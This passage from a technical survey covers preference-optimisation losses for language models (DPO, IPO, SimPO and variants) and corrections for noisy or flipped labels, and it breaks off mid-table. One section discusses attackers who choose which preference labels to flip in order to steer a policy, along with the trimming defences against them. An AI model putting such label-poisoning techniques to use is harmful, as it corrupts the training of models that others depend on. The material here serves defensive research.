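| Reward distillation | Squared | Difference in reward model scores |

As L goes to infinity, σ(L) goes to 1, so the second term of the KL distance vanishes and the first becomes −log σ(beta × h), which is the DPO loss.

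The framework also includes SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which has no reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. The match is loose because it needs a reference whose log-probability is proportional to length, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues admit is not a valid probability distribution. Subtracting a term proportional to length is also not the same as dividing by length.

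With the squared distance, eta is redundant because beta can absorb it, so they fix it at 1. With the KL distance, they tune both, trying values of eta from 1 to 100 in their offline runs. The logistic curve has a scale of its own, so under the KL distance beta can absorb eta exactly only when the policy can match every label. Suppose one pair has two conflicting labels, 0 and 4. The squared distance fits their average, 2, while the KL distance averages the corresponding probabilities and fits 1.05. Doubling both labels raises the squared fit to 4 but the KL fit only to 1.10. Doubling beta as well would restore the original h under the squared distance but cut it by almost half under the KL distance.

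Both distances extend to more than two responses per prompt. The KL version turns the rewards into a probability distribution over the responses, with each probability proportional to exp(eta × reward), and does the same with the implicit rewards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare this to the variance scaling in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation for each prompt. Both methods limit the influence of large rewards, but they treat small ones differently. The KL version turns rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 into nearly equal probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the differences between them. The squared version, trained on fresh responses, has the same gradient as RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others, so regression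 on reward differences and reinforcement learning can be the same algorithm.

### How hard each label pulls

The slope of the loss with respect to beta × h determines how hard a pair pulls on the policy. The size of this slope is |beta × h − L| for the squared distance and |σ(beta × h) − σ(L)| for the KL distance. At the start of training beta × h is 0, which gives these values:

| Label | Pull, squared distance | Pull, KL distance |
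| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.482 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.500 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 0.500 |

For small labels, the KL pull is about a quarter of the squared pull, so the two distances weight pairs in nearly the same proportions. The proportions differ at large labels. Raising the label from 1 to 8 multiplies the squared pull by eight but only about doubles the KL pull, which cannot exceed 0.5 at this point.

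One extreme label can therefore dominate the squared loss. Suppose 99 pairs have a label of 1 and a fault in the reward model gives one more pair a label of 100. That pair initially pulls harder than the other 99 combined under the squared distance, but contributes only about 2% of the total pull under the KL distance. If the policy had to give all 100 pairs the same gap, the best fit would be 1.99 under the squared distance and 1.01 under the KL distance.

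The KL distance, however, hardly separates large labels. For a pair with a label of 8 whose implicit difference has reached 4, the pull is 4 under the squared distance but only 0.018 under the KL distance. Both distances still have their minimum at 8, but training with the KL distance may stop long before reaching it. At an implicit difference of 4 and beta = 1, the loser's odds have fallen by a factor of 55, which is plenty if the losing response is just clumsily worded but too little if it gives dangerous advice. Even so, the KL distance did better than the squared distance in NVIDIA's own trials, which a later section covers.

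### Curvature and the base policy

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse another drawback of a loss that flattens out. Their results compare losses for binary labels, +1 or −1, not ways of fitting real-valued ones.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov bound how far a policy with near-minimal loss can be from an ideal policy, which minimises the expected loss on every pair separately. With the logistic loss, Bradley-Terry preferences and a suitable beta, the ideal policy is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The squared loss recovers the true reward only if the probability of winning is 0.5 plus half the reward difference. Under this linear model, a win is certain at a reward difference of 1, and the researchers concede that the model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

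The proof first shows that if the loss exceeds its minimum by ε, the mean squared error of the log-ratio differences is at most 2ε/c. Here c is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. Where the loss is nearly flat, a policy can be far from the correct difference while barely increasing the loss. IPO's loss, (z − 1)², has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at z = 0, 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.0003 at z = 8.

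The full bound on the average KL(ideal, policy) is

√(ε/c) + √(C × ε/c) + (e^R/2) × (C × ε/c).

C measures coverage of the ideal policy's responses, and R is the largest size the log-ratio difference can reach. Low curvature and a large R both weaken the guarantee. Logistic loss with hard labels tends to produce both, because h keeps growing and the loss flattens as it grows.

The base policy is the policy whose probabilities appear in the denominators of h. It doesn't appear in the bound, but it changes which policy is ideal and whether the trained model can represent that policy. DPO and IPO use the reference policy as the base. If the base is a constant instead, as in the basic loss of Su and colleagues, the reference drops out of the loss, and the ideal policy does not depend on how likely each response was under the reference.

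Agarwal and colleagues tested both choices on TL;DR, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters that they had fine-tuned on summaries from the dataset. They combined two losses with two base policies and trained each version for 20,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step and a small extra KL penalty. They tried beta values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and report results at 0.1 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss. The choice of beta made little difference for the squared loss. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries with those of the starting model, using a prompt that favoured very short, high-quality summaries.

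All four versions improved at a similar rate at first. The logistic versions peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared versions peaked after a similar number of steps and stayed near that level. The log-probabilities of both winners and losers fell in every run, mildly with the squared loss and sharply with the logistic loss. Measurements on the last batch of training show the difference:

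| Loss | Base policy | Average log-ratio difference | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | Reference | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | Constant | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | Reference | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | Constant | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Multiplying by beta gives implicit reward differences of about 7.3 for the logistic loss and 2.3 for the squared loss, which overshoots its label of 1. With the averages as R, the factor e^R/2 is about 54 for squared loss with the reference policy and about 3 × 10^31 for DPO. A bound that large gives no information about how bad the policy will be, so the theory predicts which loss is safer but not by how much.

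The reference policy was consistently a better base than a constant with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the two bases did equally well against the starting model. When they were compared directly, the constant did slightly better early on and the reference policy did much better after about 5,000 steps, but by then both versions wrote poor summaries.

The test used one small model and one dataset, and stopping at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. It also changed the target along with the loss, since the logistic loss has an infinite label and the squared loss has a label of 1. It therefore doesn't show that the squared distance works better than the KL distance when both have the same finite label. At its minimum, the KL distance has a curvature of σ(L) × (1 − σ(L)), which is 0.197 for a label of 1, 0.105 for 2 and 0.0003 for 8. Lowering eta and beta by the same factor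 leaves the targets for h unchanged and moves large labels into the curved part of the loss.

### Dynamic target margins

Some methods take the target from the policy's own probabilities instead of an outside score. They usually build on SimPO, whose loss is log(1 + e^(−(z − γ))), where z is beta times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. The margin γ works like the offset of Amini and colleagues but is the same for every pair.

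Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair its own margin and recompute it throughout training. The margins minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−(z − margin))) + τ × KL(margins, uniform),

while their average stays at the original γ. For the KL term, the method rescales the margins so that they add up to 1. Increasing a margin costs little when z is already large, so pairs with large gaps gain margin at the expense of pairs with small or negative gaps. A higher τ keeps the margins closer together. The method adds less than 1% to training time.

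The idea is to give less influence to pairs with a small gap, because they are often ambiguous or mislabelled. But a small gap can also mean that the policy hasn't yet learned a correctly labelled pair, and the method cannot distinguish these cases.

Adjusting the margin changes each pair's influence only modestly. Suppose the original margin is 0.4. For an ambiguous pair at z = 0, lowering the margin to 0.2 reduces the pull from 0.599 to 0.550. For a pair at z = 2, raising it to 0.6 increases the pull from 0.168 to 0.198, which is still only a little over a third of the ambiguous pair's pull.

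Sun, Wu and colleagues interpret their method as label smoothing that is stronger for ambiguous pairs. Their formula supports this when the policy ranks a pair incorrectly, but not when it ranks the pair correctly by a small gap. At z = 1, lowering the margin from 0.4 to 0.2 gives a smoothing value of −0.06, the opposite of smoothing. The formula also assumes that the change in margin is much smaller than z, which excludes the most ambiguous pairs.

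They trained four models on UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses. The table averages two AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, with and without length correction, and the Arena-Hard score.

| Model | DPO | DPO, dynamic margins | SimPO | SimPO, dynamic margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
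| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

Every average improved. Many of the gains on single benchmarks are close to the margin of error, but with SimPO, the Arena-Hard score rose by about 6 points on three of the four models. The method has an extra setting, τ, which the researchers tuned for each model and say has a significant effect.

The evidence that dynamic margins protect against wrong labels is weaker. With 10% of the labels flipped for Mistral, dynamic margins raised SimPO's average from 24.9 to 26.3, and with 20% flipped, from 23.1 to 24.7. The method still helped, but these gains of 1.4 and 1.6 points are smaller than the 2.1-point gain on the original data.

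### The ratio margin of ξ-DPO

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, address the difficulty of tuning SimPO's beta and γ together. When they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs with small reward gaps, with beta at 2, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with large gaps, with beta at 10, the same change only moved it from 31.5% to 30.2%. They conclude that the effect of γ depends on the gaps in the data. Part of the contrast may come from beta, because the target for the difference in average log-probability is γ/beta. That target ran from 3 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second, so the two ranges barely overlap.

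Their solution is to measure the gap as a ratio. If a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the winner and loser, the ratio is

(a_w − a_l)/|a_w + a_l|.

Beta would multiply both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. With averages of −0.8 and −1.2, for example, the ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Training minimises the squared distance between this ratio and a target, ξ, treating the denominator as a constant when computing gradients. Pairs already past the target have almost no effect, because a leaky ReLU shrinks their error to nearly zero. The loss is therefore close to the truncated quadratic described earlier.

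Fan and colleagues set the target at a percentile of the ratios under the starting model. They used the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model, which can separate responses of similar quality, and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one. The resulting targets were 0.35 and 0.28 with the strong reward model and 0.9 and 0.45 with the weaker one. With a target of 0.35, the loser's average log-probability should be about twice as far below zero as the winner's, and with a target of 0.9 it should be 19 times as far.

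The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. AlphaDPO is a SimPO variant that adjusts γ during training using a reference model.

| Model and labels | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, weaker reward model | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B, weaker reward model | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
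| Gemma 2 9B, stronger reward model | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

The lead over AlphaDPO is at most 2 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results. The choice of percentile mattered little within the ranges tested. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile raised the second Llama model's win rate from 56.4% to 57.5%. The leaky ReLU, which ignores pairs past the target, mattered far more. Without it, the same model scored 21.7%, below its 24.0% before preference training. Only about 5% of pairs start above the target, so much of the drop probably comes from pairs that pass it during training and then get pulled back.

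Like IPO, ξ-DPO gives every pair the same target. That target doesn't estimate a reward difference, so the guarantee in the first section doesn't apply. Dynamic margins vary by pair, but they reflect the policy's existing preferences. Both groups trained on pairs that a reward model had scored, but used only the order of the scores. Neither compared its margins with labels made from the score differences, so their results don't show whether an adaptive margin can replace such labels.

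### Choosing a scale and a loss

The following procedure applies these results to labels made from scores.

1. Find the unit. If some pairs have human votes, choose the eta for which σ(eta × score difference) best matches the vote shares. Otherwise, divide every label by the standard deviation of all the labels and tune beta.
2. Compare the spread of scores across prompts. Standardise by prompt only if the differences in spread seem to come from the scorer, and set a minimum divisor so that near-ties stay small.
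3. Read the pairs with the largest labels and remove obvious errors. If a cap is still necessary, apply it to the scores before subtracting them.
4. Choose beta by looking at L/beta for typical and extreme pairs. Raising e to that power gives the change in odds that the label requires, and a change of a billionfold usually means that beta is too small.
5. Use the squared distance if the sizes of the labels are reliable, including the large ones. Use the KL distance if the labels began as probabilities or if a few of them may be wildly wrong. With the KL distance, tune eta and beta separately, and lower both if differences between labels above 4 matter.
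6. Track h and the winners' log-probabilities during training. Stop if h runs far past the labels or the winners' log-probabilities fall sharply.

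## Correcting for flipped and corrupted labels

A label with the wrong sign trains the policy to rank two responses in the wrong order, and a good choice of scale or loss only limits how strongly the policy learns the mistake. Several methods correct for such errors, but each suits errors that arise in a particular way, and some do harm when the errors arise differently.

### Random flips, close calls and attacks

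Suppose an annotation tool swaps the two responses on one pair in ten and nobody notices. The fault reverses labels equally often on near-ties and on obvious cases, so the flip rate is a constant, e. If a fraction p of the labels would favor y1 without the fault, the recorded share is

q = e + (1 − 2e) × p.

Human errors differ from random flips because most of them fall on close pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, a rater picks the worse response 38% of the time when the reward difference is 0.5, 12% when it is 2, and 2% when it is 4. The log-odds formula uses the rate of these mistakes to measure the reward difference, so DPO with many votes per pair already accounts for them. Correcting for them as if they were random flips overestimates the difference. If the true difference is 2 and a developer assumes that 10% of the votes are flips, solving the formula above for p gives 97.6% instead of 88%,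 which raises the estimated difference from 2 to 3.7.

If the labels are numerical, close pairs also have the smallest errors when the sign is wrong. Flipping a label of 0.2 in 40% of cases lowers its average by 0.16, the same amount as flipping a label of 4 in only 2% of cases.

An attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels will pick the pairs whose reversal moves the policy furthest in the direction the attacker wants, so deliberate corruption has no fixed rate.

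| Correction | Errors it addresses | What the developer sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cDPO (label smoothing) | Random flips at a constant rate | Flip rate |
| rDPO (unbiased loss) | Random flips at a constant rate | Flip rate |
| ROPO (down-weighting and filtering) | Random flips, rate unknown but below 50% | Strength of down-weighting, share of pairs to discard |
| Symmetric losses | Random flips, rate unknown but below 50% | Nothing about the noise |
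| SquareχPO (squared loss on probabilities) | Random flips and a small share of arbitrary labels | Rate of the random flips, if any |
| Dynamic labels | Chance results on rarely compared pairs | Speed of the label updates |
| Trim-K | Up to K flips chosen by an attacker | K |

None of these methods estimates a flip rate that rises as the reward difference shrinks.

### How flips shrink the average label

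Take a pair whose correct label is L. With flips at rate e, the recorded label is L with probability 1 − e and −L with probability e, so its average is

(1 − e) × L − e × L = (1 − 2e) × L.

The square of the recorded label is always L², so its variance is

L² − (1 − 2e)² × L² = 4e(1 − e) × L².

Squared loss fits the average of the recorded labels, so if the true label is 2 and its sign is flipped at a rate of e = 0.2, the policy learns a difference of 1.2. Dividing every recorded label by 1 − 2e, here 0.6, restores the average to 2 but raises the variance from 2.56 to 7.11, because the individual labels become 3.33 and −3.33. The correction therefore works only if the fit averages over many labels. A policy that memorises single labels ends up further from the true value than it would without the correction.

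Dividing all the labels by 0.6 gives the same optimum as multiplying beta by 0.6. A developer who tunes beta on held-out performance may therefore have already corrected for constant-rate flips without knowing the rate. This doesn't work if the rate varies. If flips affect 40% of the pairs with a label of 0.5 and 5% of the pairs with a label of 4, the average labels after flipping are 0.1 and 3.6. The ratio between them rises from 8 to 36, which no single constant can correct.

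### Label smoothing and the unbiased loss

Let ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) be the DPO loss, where z is the implicit reward difference with the recorded winner first. Two corrections combine it with the loss for the reversed pair:

- cDPO: (1 − e) × ℓ(z) + e × ℓ(−z)
- rDPO: [(1 − e) × ℓ(z) − e × ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

Eric Mitchell proposed cDPO, or conservative DPO, in a 2023 note. It is label smoothing with a soft label of 1 − e, where e is the flip rate, so a single label has the finite target log[(1 − e)/e], or 1.39 when e is 0.2. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced rDPO, or robust DPO, in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Some later papers print the cDPO formula under the name rDPO, but readers can recognize the actual rDPO formula by its minus sign and divisor.

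The minus sign makes rDPO unbiased. If the label is correct, the numerator is (1 − e) × ℓ(z) − e × ℓ(−z), with z measured in the correct order. If the label is flipped, ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) swap. Weighting the two cases by 1 − e and e cancels ℓ(−z) and leaves [(1 − e)² − e²] × ℓ(z), which equals (1 − 2e) × ℓ(z). Dividing by 1 − 2e makes the average equal to the DPO loss on clean labels. Applying the same method to squared loss gives regression on L/(1 − 2e), the correction derived above.

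Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, cDPO is the DPO loss plus e × z, which penalises a large gap, and rDPO is the DPO loss minus e × z/(1 − 2e), which rewards one. The table uses a flip rate of 0.2 and, in the last column, a true reward difference of 2.

| Loss | Target from a single label | Fit with unlimited votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Infinite | 0.99 |
| cDPO | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| rDPO | Infinite | 2.00 |

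With unlimited votes, cDPO makes the error worse, because the flips have already moved the vote share toward 50% and smoothing moves it closer still. With one vote per pair, cDPO has a finite target, but the rDPO loss falls without limit as z grows. The size of its gradient with respect to z never drops below e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.33 here, so rDPO strengthens DPO's tendency to push h to infinity.

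Chowdhury and colleagues also consider the exact negative log-likelihood of the noisy labels, −log[(1 − e) × σ(z) + e × σ(−z)]. They set it aside because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. With unlimited votes, though, it is still minimized at the true reward difference, so this difference changes the value of the loss but not the policy it would select.

Their guarantee applies to policies that are linear in a fixed set of features, when the training pairs cover those features well. The shortfall in reward is then at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), for d parameters, n pairs and a flip rate of e. Matching DPO on clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. For neural policies, their error bound includes a term that does not vanish with more data.

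In the main test, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, rDPO reached a reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. With the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. This flip rate shrinks IPO's average label to a fifth of its original size, so a smaller beta might have helped. Smoothing was more useful for training a separate reward model, where it raised the final policy's reward from 0.78 to 0.87. The unbiased loss raised it to 0.94.

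The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without adding flips. Relative to the starting model, the win rate rose by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. The comparison favors rDPO somewhat, because the researchers chose the assumed flip rate of 0.1 that suited rDPO best and reused it for cDPO.

### Discounting labels that the policy contradicts

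Once the policy has learned from many pairs that polite answers beat rude ones, a label that favors a rude answer looks suspicious. DPO pulls hardest on exactly such a pair. Three other losses reduce the pull:

- ROPO: c × [ℓ(z) + α × σ(−z)], where c = 4α/(1 + α)²
- Sigmoid loss: σ(−z)
- Squared loss on the probability: (1 − σ(z))²

The table compares the pull of a pair on which the policy has no opinion with that of a pair it strongly contradicts.

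| Loss | Pull at z = 0 | Pull at z = −4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| rDPO, flip rate 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Squared, on the probability | 0.25 | 0.03 |

All three depend on what the policy learns from other pairs. At the start of training, z is 0 for every pair, so a flipped label has as much influence as a correct one. Later, a correct label that goes against the general pattern loses as much influence as a flipped one.

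*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines its loss with filtering. Training alternates with a step that discards the pairs with the largest losses, normally 20% of the data. For each discarded pair's prompt, the policy generates several new responses, which the method treats as worse than the original ones. The resulting pair with the smallest loss is added to the training data, which keeps the prompt in use.

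Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid term has the same minimiser on flipped labels as on clean ones, for any flip rate below 50%. With DPO, flips shift the fitted probability by 2e × |p − 0.5|, where e is the flip rate and p is the preference probability under clean labels. The sigmoid term avoids this shift by fitting a probability of 0 or 1 to every pair, according to the majority preference, so it no longer distinguishes a 55% preference from a 95% one. This is partly why they keep a little of the DPO loss.

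With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Mistral 7B trained with ROPO beat an older OpenAI model in 87.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 83.2% for rDPO, 82.7% for DPO and 58.9% for cDPO. Most of the gain over DPO came from the new loss, which reached 86.3% by itself. Adding filtering raised that to 88.1%, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly. Without added flips, the new loss alone scored 89.2%, below DPO's 90.6%, although the DPO figure comes from a published model and not from a matched run.

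On TL;DR, ROPO led DPO by 16 points with no added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset is already noisy. But ROPO also trains on new responses, which DPO does not, and that may explain part of the lead. Their evidence on filtering is more direct. When they ranked pairs by ROPO loss, 60% of the fifth with the largest losses were flipped, compared with 34% when they ranked by DPO loss.

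### Symmetric losses and the order of responses

The sigmoid term tolerates flips because it is a *symmetric loss*, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant, K. For the sigmoid loss K is 1. The average loss under flips is then

(1 − e) × ℓ(z) + e × ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e) × ℓ(z) + e × K,

which is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The minimum stays where it was, and the developer never needs to know e. If the policy can fit each pair separately, the rate can even vary from pair to pair, as long as it stays below 50%.

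*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* builds a method called SymPO on this property and extends it to biased raters. Suppose raters reverse 30% of the labels when the second response is better but 10% when the first is. If each response is equally likely to come first, swapping the order averages the two rates to 20%, and the argument above applies.

The averaging can fail when a rater systematically favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's, which is the paper's motivating example. Swapping the order of the answers does not help, because the rater favors GPT-4's answer in either position. Suppose 30% of honest votes favor GPT-4's answer, and 40% of the votes against it are reversed. Its recorded share is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, so a model trained with a symmetric loss learns the wrong ranking.

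A symmetric loss discards the size of the gap, but the resulting policy can still improve on the reference policy. The paper's rank-preservation theorem shows that if a learned reward puts all responses in the same order as the true reward, the optimal policy for the learned reward has a higher average true reward than the reference policy, because it moves probability from worse responses to better ones. The theorem requires that the reference policy can produce every response and that not all responses are equally good.

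A policy can improve on the reference policy and still often give harmful responses. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and −10 and learned rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the reference is uniform and beta is 1. The average true reward rises from −2.33 to −1.94, as the theorem guarantees, but the policy still gives the harmful third response 30% of the time. The researchers also tested symmetric losses on a synthetic task built from handwritten digits and on language models, and report that SymPO improved policies trained on noisy preferences.

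### Squared loss on probabilities

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps information about the size of the reward gap. Its squared loss, unlike IPO's, first converts the implicit reward difference z into a probability, σ(z), and compares that with the recorded label of 0 or 1. With many votes, the best-fitting probability is the vote share, so its log-odds recover the reward difference, as in DPO. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss cannot exceed 1 on any pair, which limits the damage from a wrong label.

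When labels are flipped at random at a known rate e, one correction rewrites them as +1 and −1, divides them by 1 − 2e, and fits 2σ(z) − 1 to the result. The rate is known in label privacy, where a system keeps individual opinions secret by flipping each rater's answer with a chosen probability before storing it.

The method also changes the implicit reward. It adds the ratio policy(y)/reference(y) to the logarithm of that ratio, which discourages the policy from raising any response's probability far above the reference. As a result, the guarantee requires coverage only of the policy used for comparison. It also allows a fraction α of the labels to come from arbitrary distributions, a setting known as Huber corruption. The shortfall in reward is at most a constant times

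√(log(number of candidate policies)/n)/(1 − 2e) + √α.

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If 1% of the labels are corrupt, √α is 0.1, and the constant multiplying it includes exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. When R is 2, exp(2R) is about 55, so the guarantee is loose even for light corruption. But Zhou and colleagues point out that, unlike the bound for rDPO, theirs shrinks to zero on uncorrupted data even for general policy classes. The work is theoretical, so how the loss performs on language models remains open.

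### Labels that change during training

A label can mislead without any fault in the annotation. If a good response appears in only one comparison, it may lose by chance, and training then makes a policy that already preferred it worse. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, address this by moving each label toward the policy's current opinion. At each step the new label is

(1 − γ) × old label + γ × stationary label,

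where the stationary label is the value at which the pair would stop pulling on the policy. For a pair with one recorded vote, the label starts at 1 and the stationary label is the policy's own probability that the winner is better. Suppose that probability is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. If the pair is so rare that the policy barely moves, the label falls to 0.93 after one step and about 0.39 after twenty, by which time little pull remains. On a frequently compared pair, the policy reaches the recorded preference before the label has drifted far.

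Rashidinejad and Tian prove, for a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response, that rarely compared pairs stay close to the starting policy and that the error on frequently compared pairs shrinks exponentially. That error is measured against the recorded vote share, so random label flips on those frequently compared pairs go uncorrected.

They combined dynamic labels with their own training objective, POWER, on two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and two datasets with no added flips. Dynamic labels raised POWER's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 2.0 to 3.6 points, and the combination beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points. In the same comparison, ROPO beat DPO by only 0.2 to 2.7 points, and cDPO ranged from 1.5 points below DPO to 1.4 above it. ROPO's large gains and cDPO's large losses in Liang and colleagues' tests may therefore depend on the data and settings.

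### Trimming against label-flip attacks

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defence against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. It studies policies that are linear in fixed features. Flipping a pair changes its DPO loss by exactly z, as shown earlier, and z is a linear function of the parameters for these policies. The flip therefore shifts the gradient by a constant vector, whose length is beta times the distance between the two responses' features. The developer can compute that length before training, without knowing which labels are wrong.

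Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest shifts, and Soft-Trim-K gives them small weights instead. Neither method identifies the flipped labels. If the attacker flips at most K of N labels, the error that Trim-K leaves in the gradient is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the bias from discarding good data, which is at most 4 × beta × K/N, and the second is K/(N − K) times the largest shift among the remaining pairs. Dividing this sum by the curvature of the loss gives a bound on the distance between the trained policy and the clean one. The curvature can be small, which makes this bound large, so the researchers also tried a quadratic penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting point.

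The experiments tested the defences on 160,000 pairs from SHP, using text embeddings from a small frozen model, with 30% of the labels flipped in three ways. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data, so lower is better. This divergence measures how well a defence undoes the attack, not the quality of the responses.

| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest shifts | Flips toward a chosen policy |
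| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones, even though it had the correct flip rate. Its reward for larger gaps pushes the policy along the sum of all the recorded preferences. Random flips only shrink that sum, but an attacker can turn it in another direction.

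Trimming worked when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those with the largest shifts, so trimming left most of the flips in place and removed nearly 28,000 correct labels. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in that attack, and trimming adds a little.

Both defences change the policy even without an attack. On clean data with K still at 30%, the learned policy ended 0.018 from the clean policy with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. With the penalty and no trimming, it ended 0.069 away. In smaller tests on three datasets with 5% targeted flips, no version clearly beat plain DPO, and every version with the penalty ended further from the clean policy. Yang and colleagues also tried a small nonlinear policy, and trimming with the penalty again helped against a 30% attack. The guarantees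 do not cover this policy, because the shifts change as it learns.

### Estimating the flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues choose the flip rate by trying several values and checking accuracy on held-out pairs. If the held-out labels are also flipped at random with rate e, a policy with true accuracy a scores e + (1 − 2e) × a on average, so the better policy still scores higher, though the differences shrink. But accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so it is weak evidence that the gaps have the right size.

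A more direct method is to plant pairs with an obvious answer, such as a good reply against gibberish. Honest mistakes are rare on these pairs, so the share of wrong labels estimates the constant flip rate. With 20 errors in 200 planted pairs, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 2 points. Disagreement between raters on ordinary pairs is a poor estimate of the flip rate because honest raters also disagree. At a reward difference of 2, two honest raters disagree 21% of the time, and attributing this to random flips would give a flip rate of 12%. The noise levels of 20% to 40% that Liang and colleagues cite for preference data also shouldn't be treated as flip rates, because they include ambiguous pairs.

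The next table shows what a wrong estimate costs if the true flip rate is 0.2 and the correct difference is 2.

| Assumed flip rate | Squared loss, labels divided by 1 − 2e | rDPO with unlimited votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 3.10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | Infinite |

If the estimated flip rate is too low, the correction removes only part of the shrinkage. If it is too high, the correction exaggerates the gap, and rDPO has no finite target for any pair whose recorded vote share exceeds 1 minus the estimated rate. With squared loss, a constant error in the rate only rescales the labels, so tuning beta can compensate for it.

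K is harder to set, because an attacker does not flip planted pairs at the same rate as the rest of the data. Yang and colleagues tried choosing K by comparing against a clean policy, which a real developer would not have. Without the penalty, the best choice was K = 0 (no trimming) in 16 of 18 runs, even though the attacker had flipped 20% of the labels.

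## How label errors change the trained policy

Corrections for flipped labels don't fix other kinds of error, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers. Because the regression has a known solution, one can calculate how any such error changes the policy.

### From a wrong label to a wrong policy

Suppose each label is the true reward difference plus an error, and the errors are themselves differences of some function e(y), which is positive for responses that the labels overrate:

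L(y1, y2) = [r(y1) + e(y1)] − [r(y2) + e(y2)].

These are the correct labels for a different reward, r + e. Under the conditions in the first section, the regression therefore returns a policy proportional to

reference(y) × exp([r(y) + e(y)]/beta),

which is exactly optimal for the wrong reward. The training loss can reach zero, so the training curve gives no sign of a problem. Errors in labels made from reward model scores always have this form.

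The cost follows from the derivation of the optimal policy, where dividing the objective by −beta gave KL(policy, optimal) − log Z. Multiplying by −beta again, a policy scores beta × log Z − beta × KL(policy, optimal) on the objective. The optimal policy scores beta × log Z, so the fitted policy falls short by

loss = beta × KL(fitted, optimal).

This identity is exact. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives the version for multi-step tasks, which sums the KL terms over the steps.

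Suppose the labels overrate C by 1.5 in the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and beta = 1.

| Response | True reward | Reward implied by the labels | Optimal probability | Fitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
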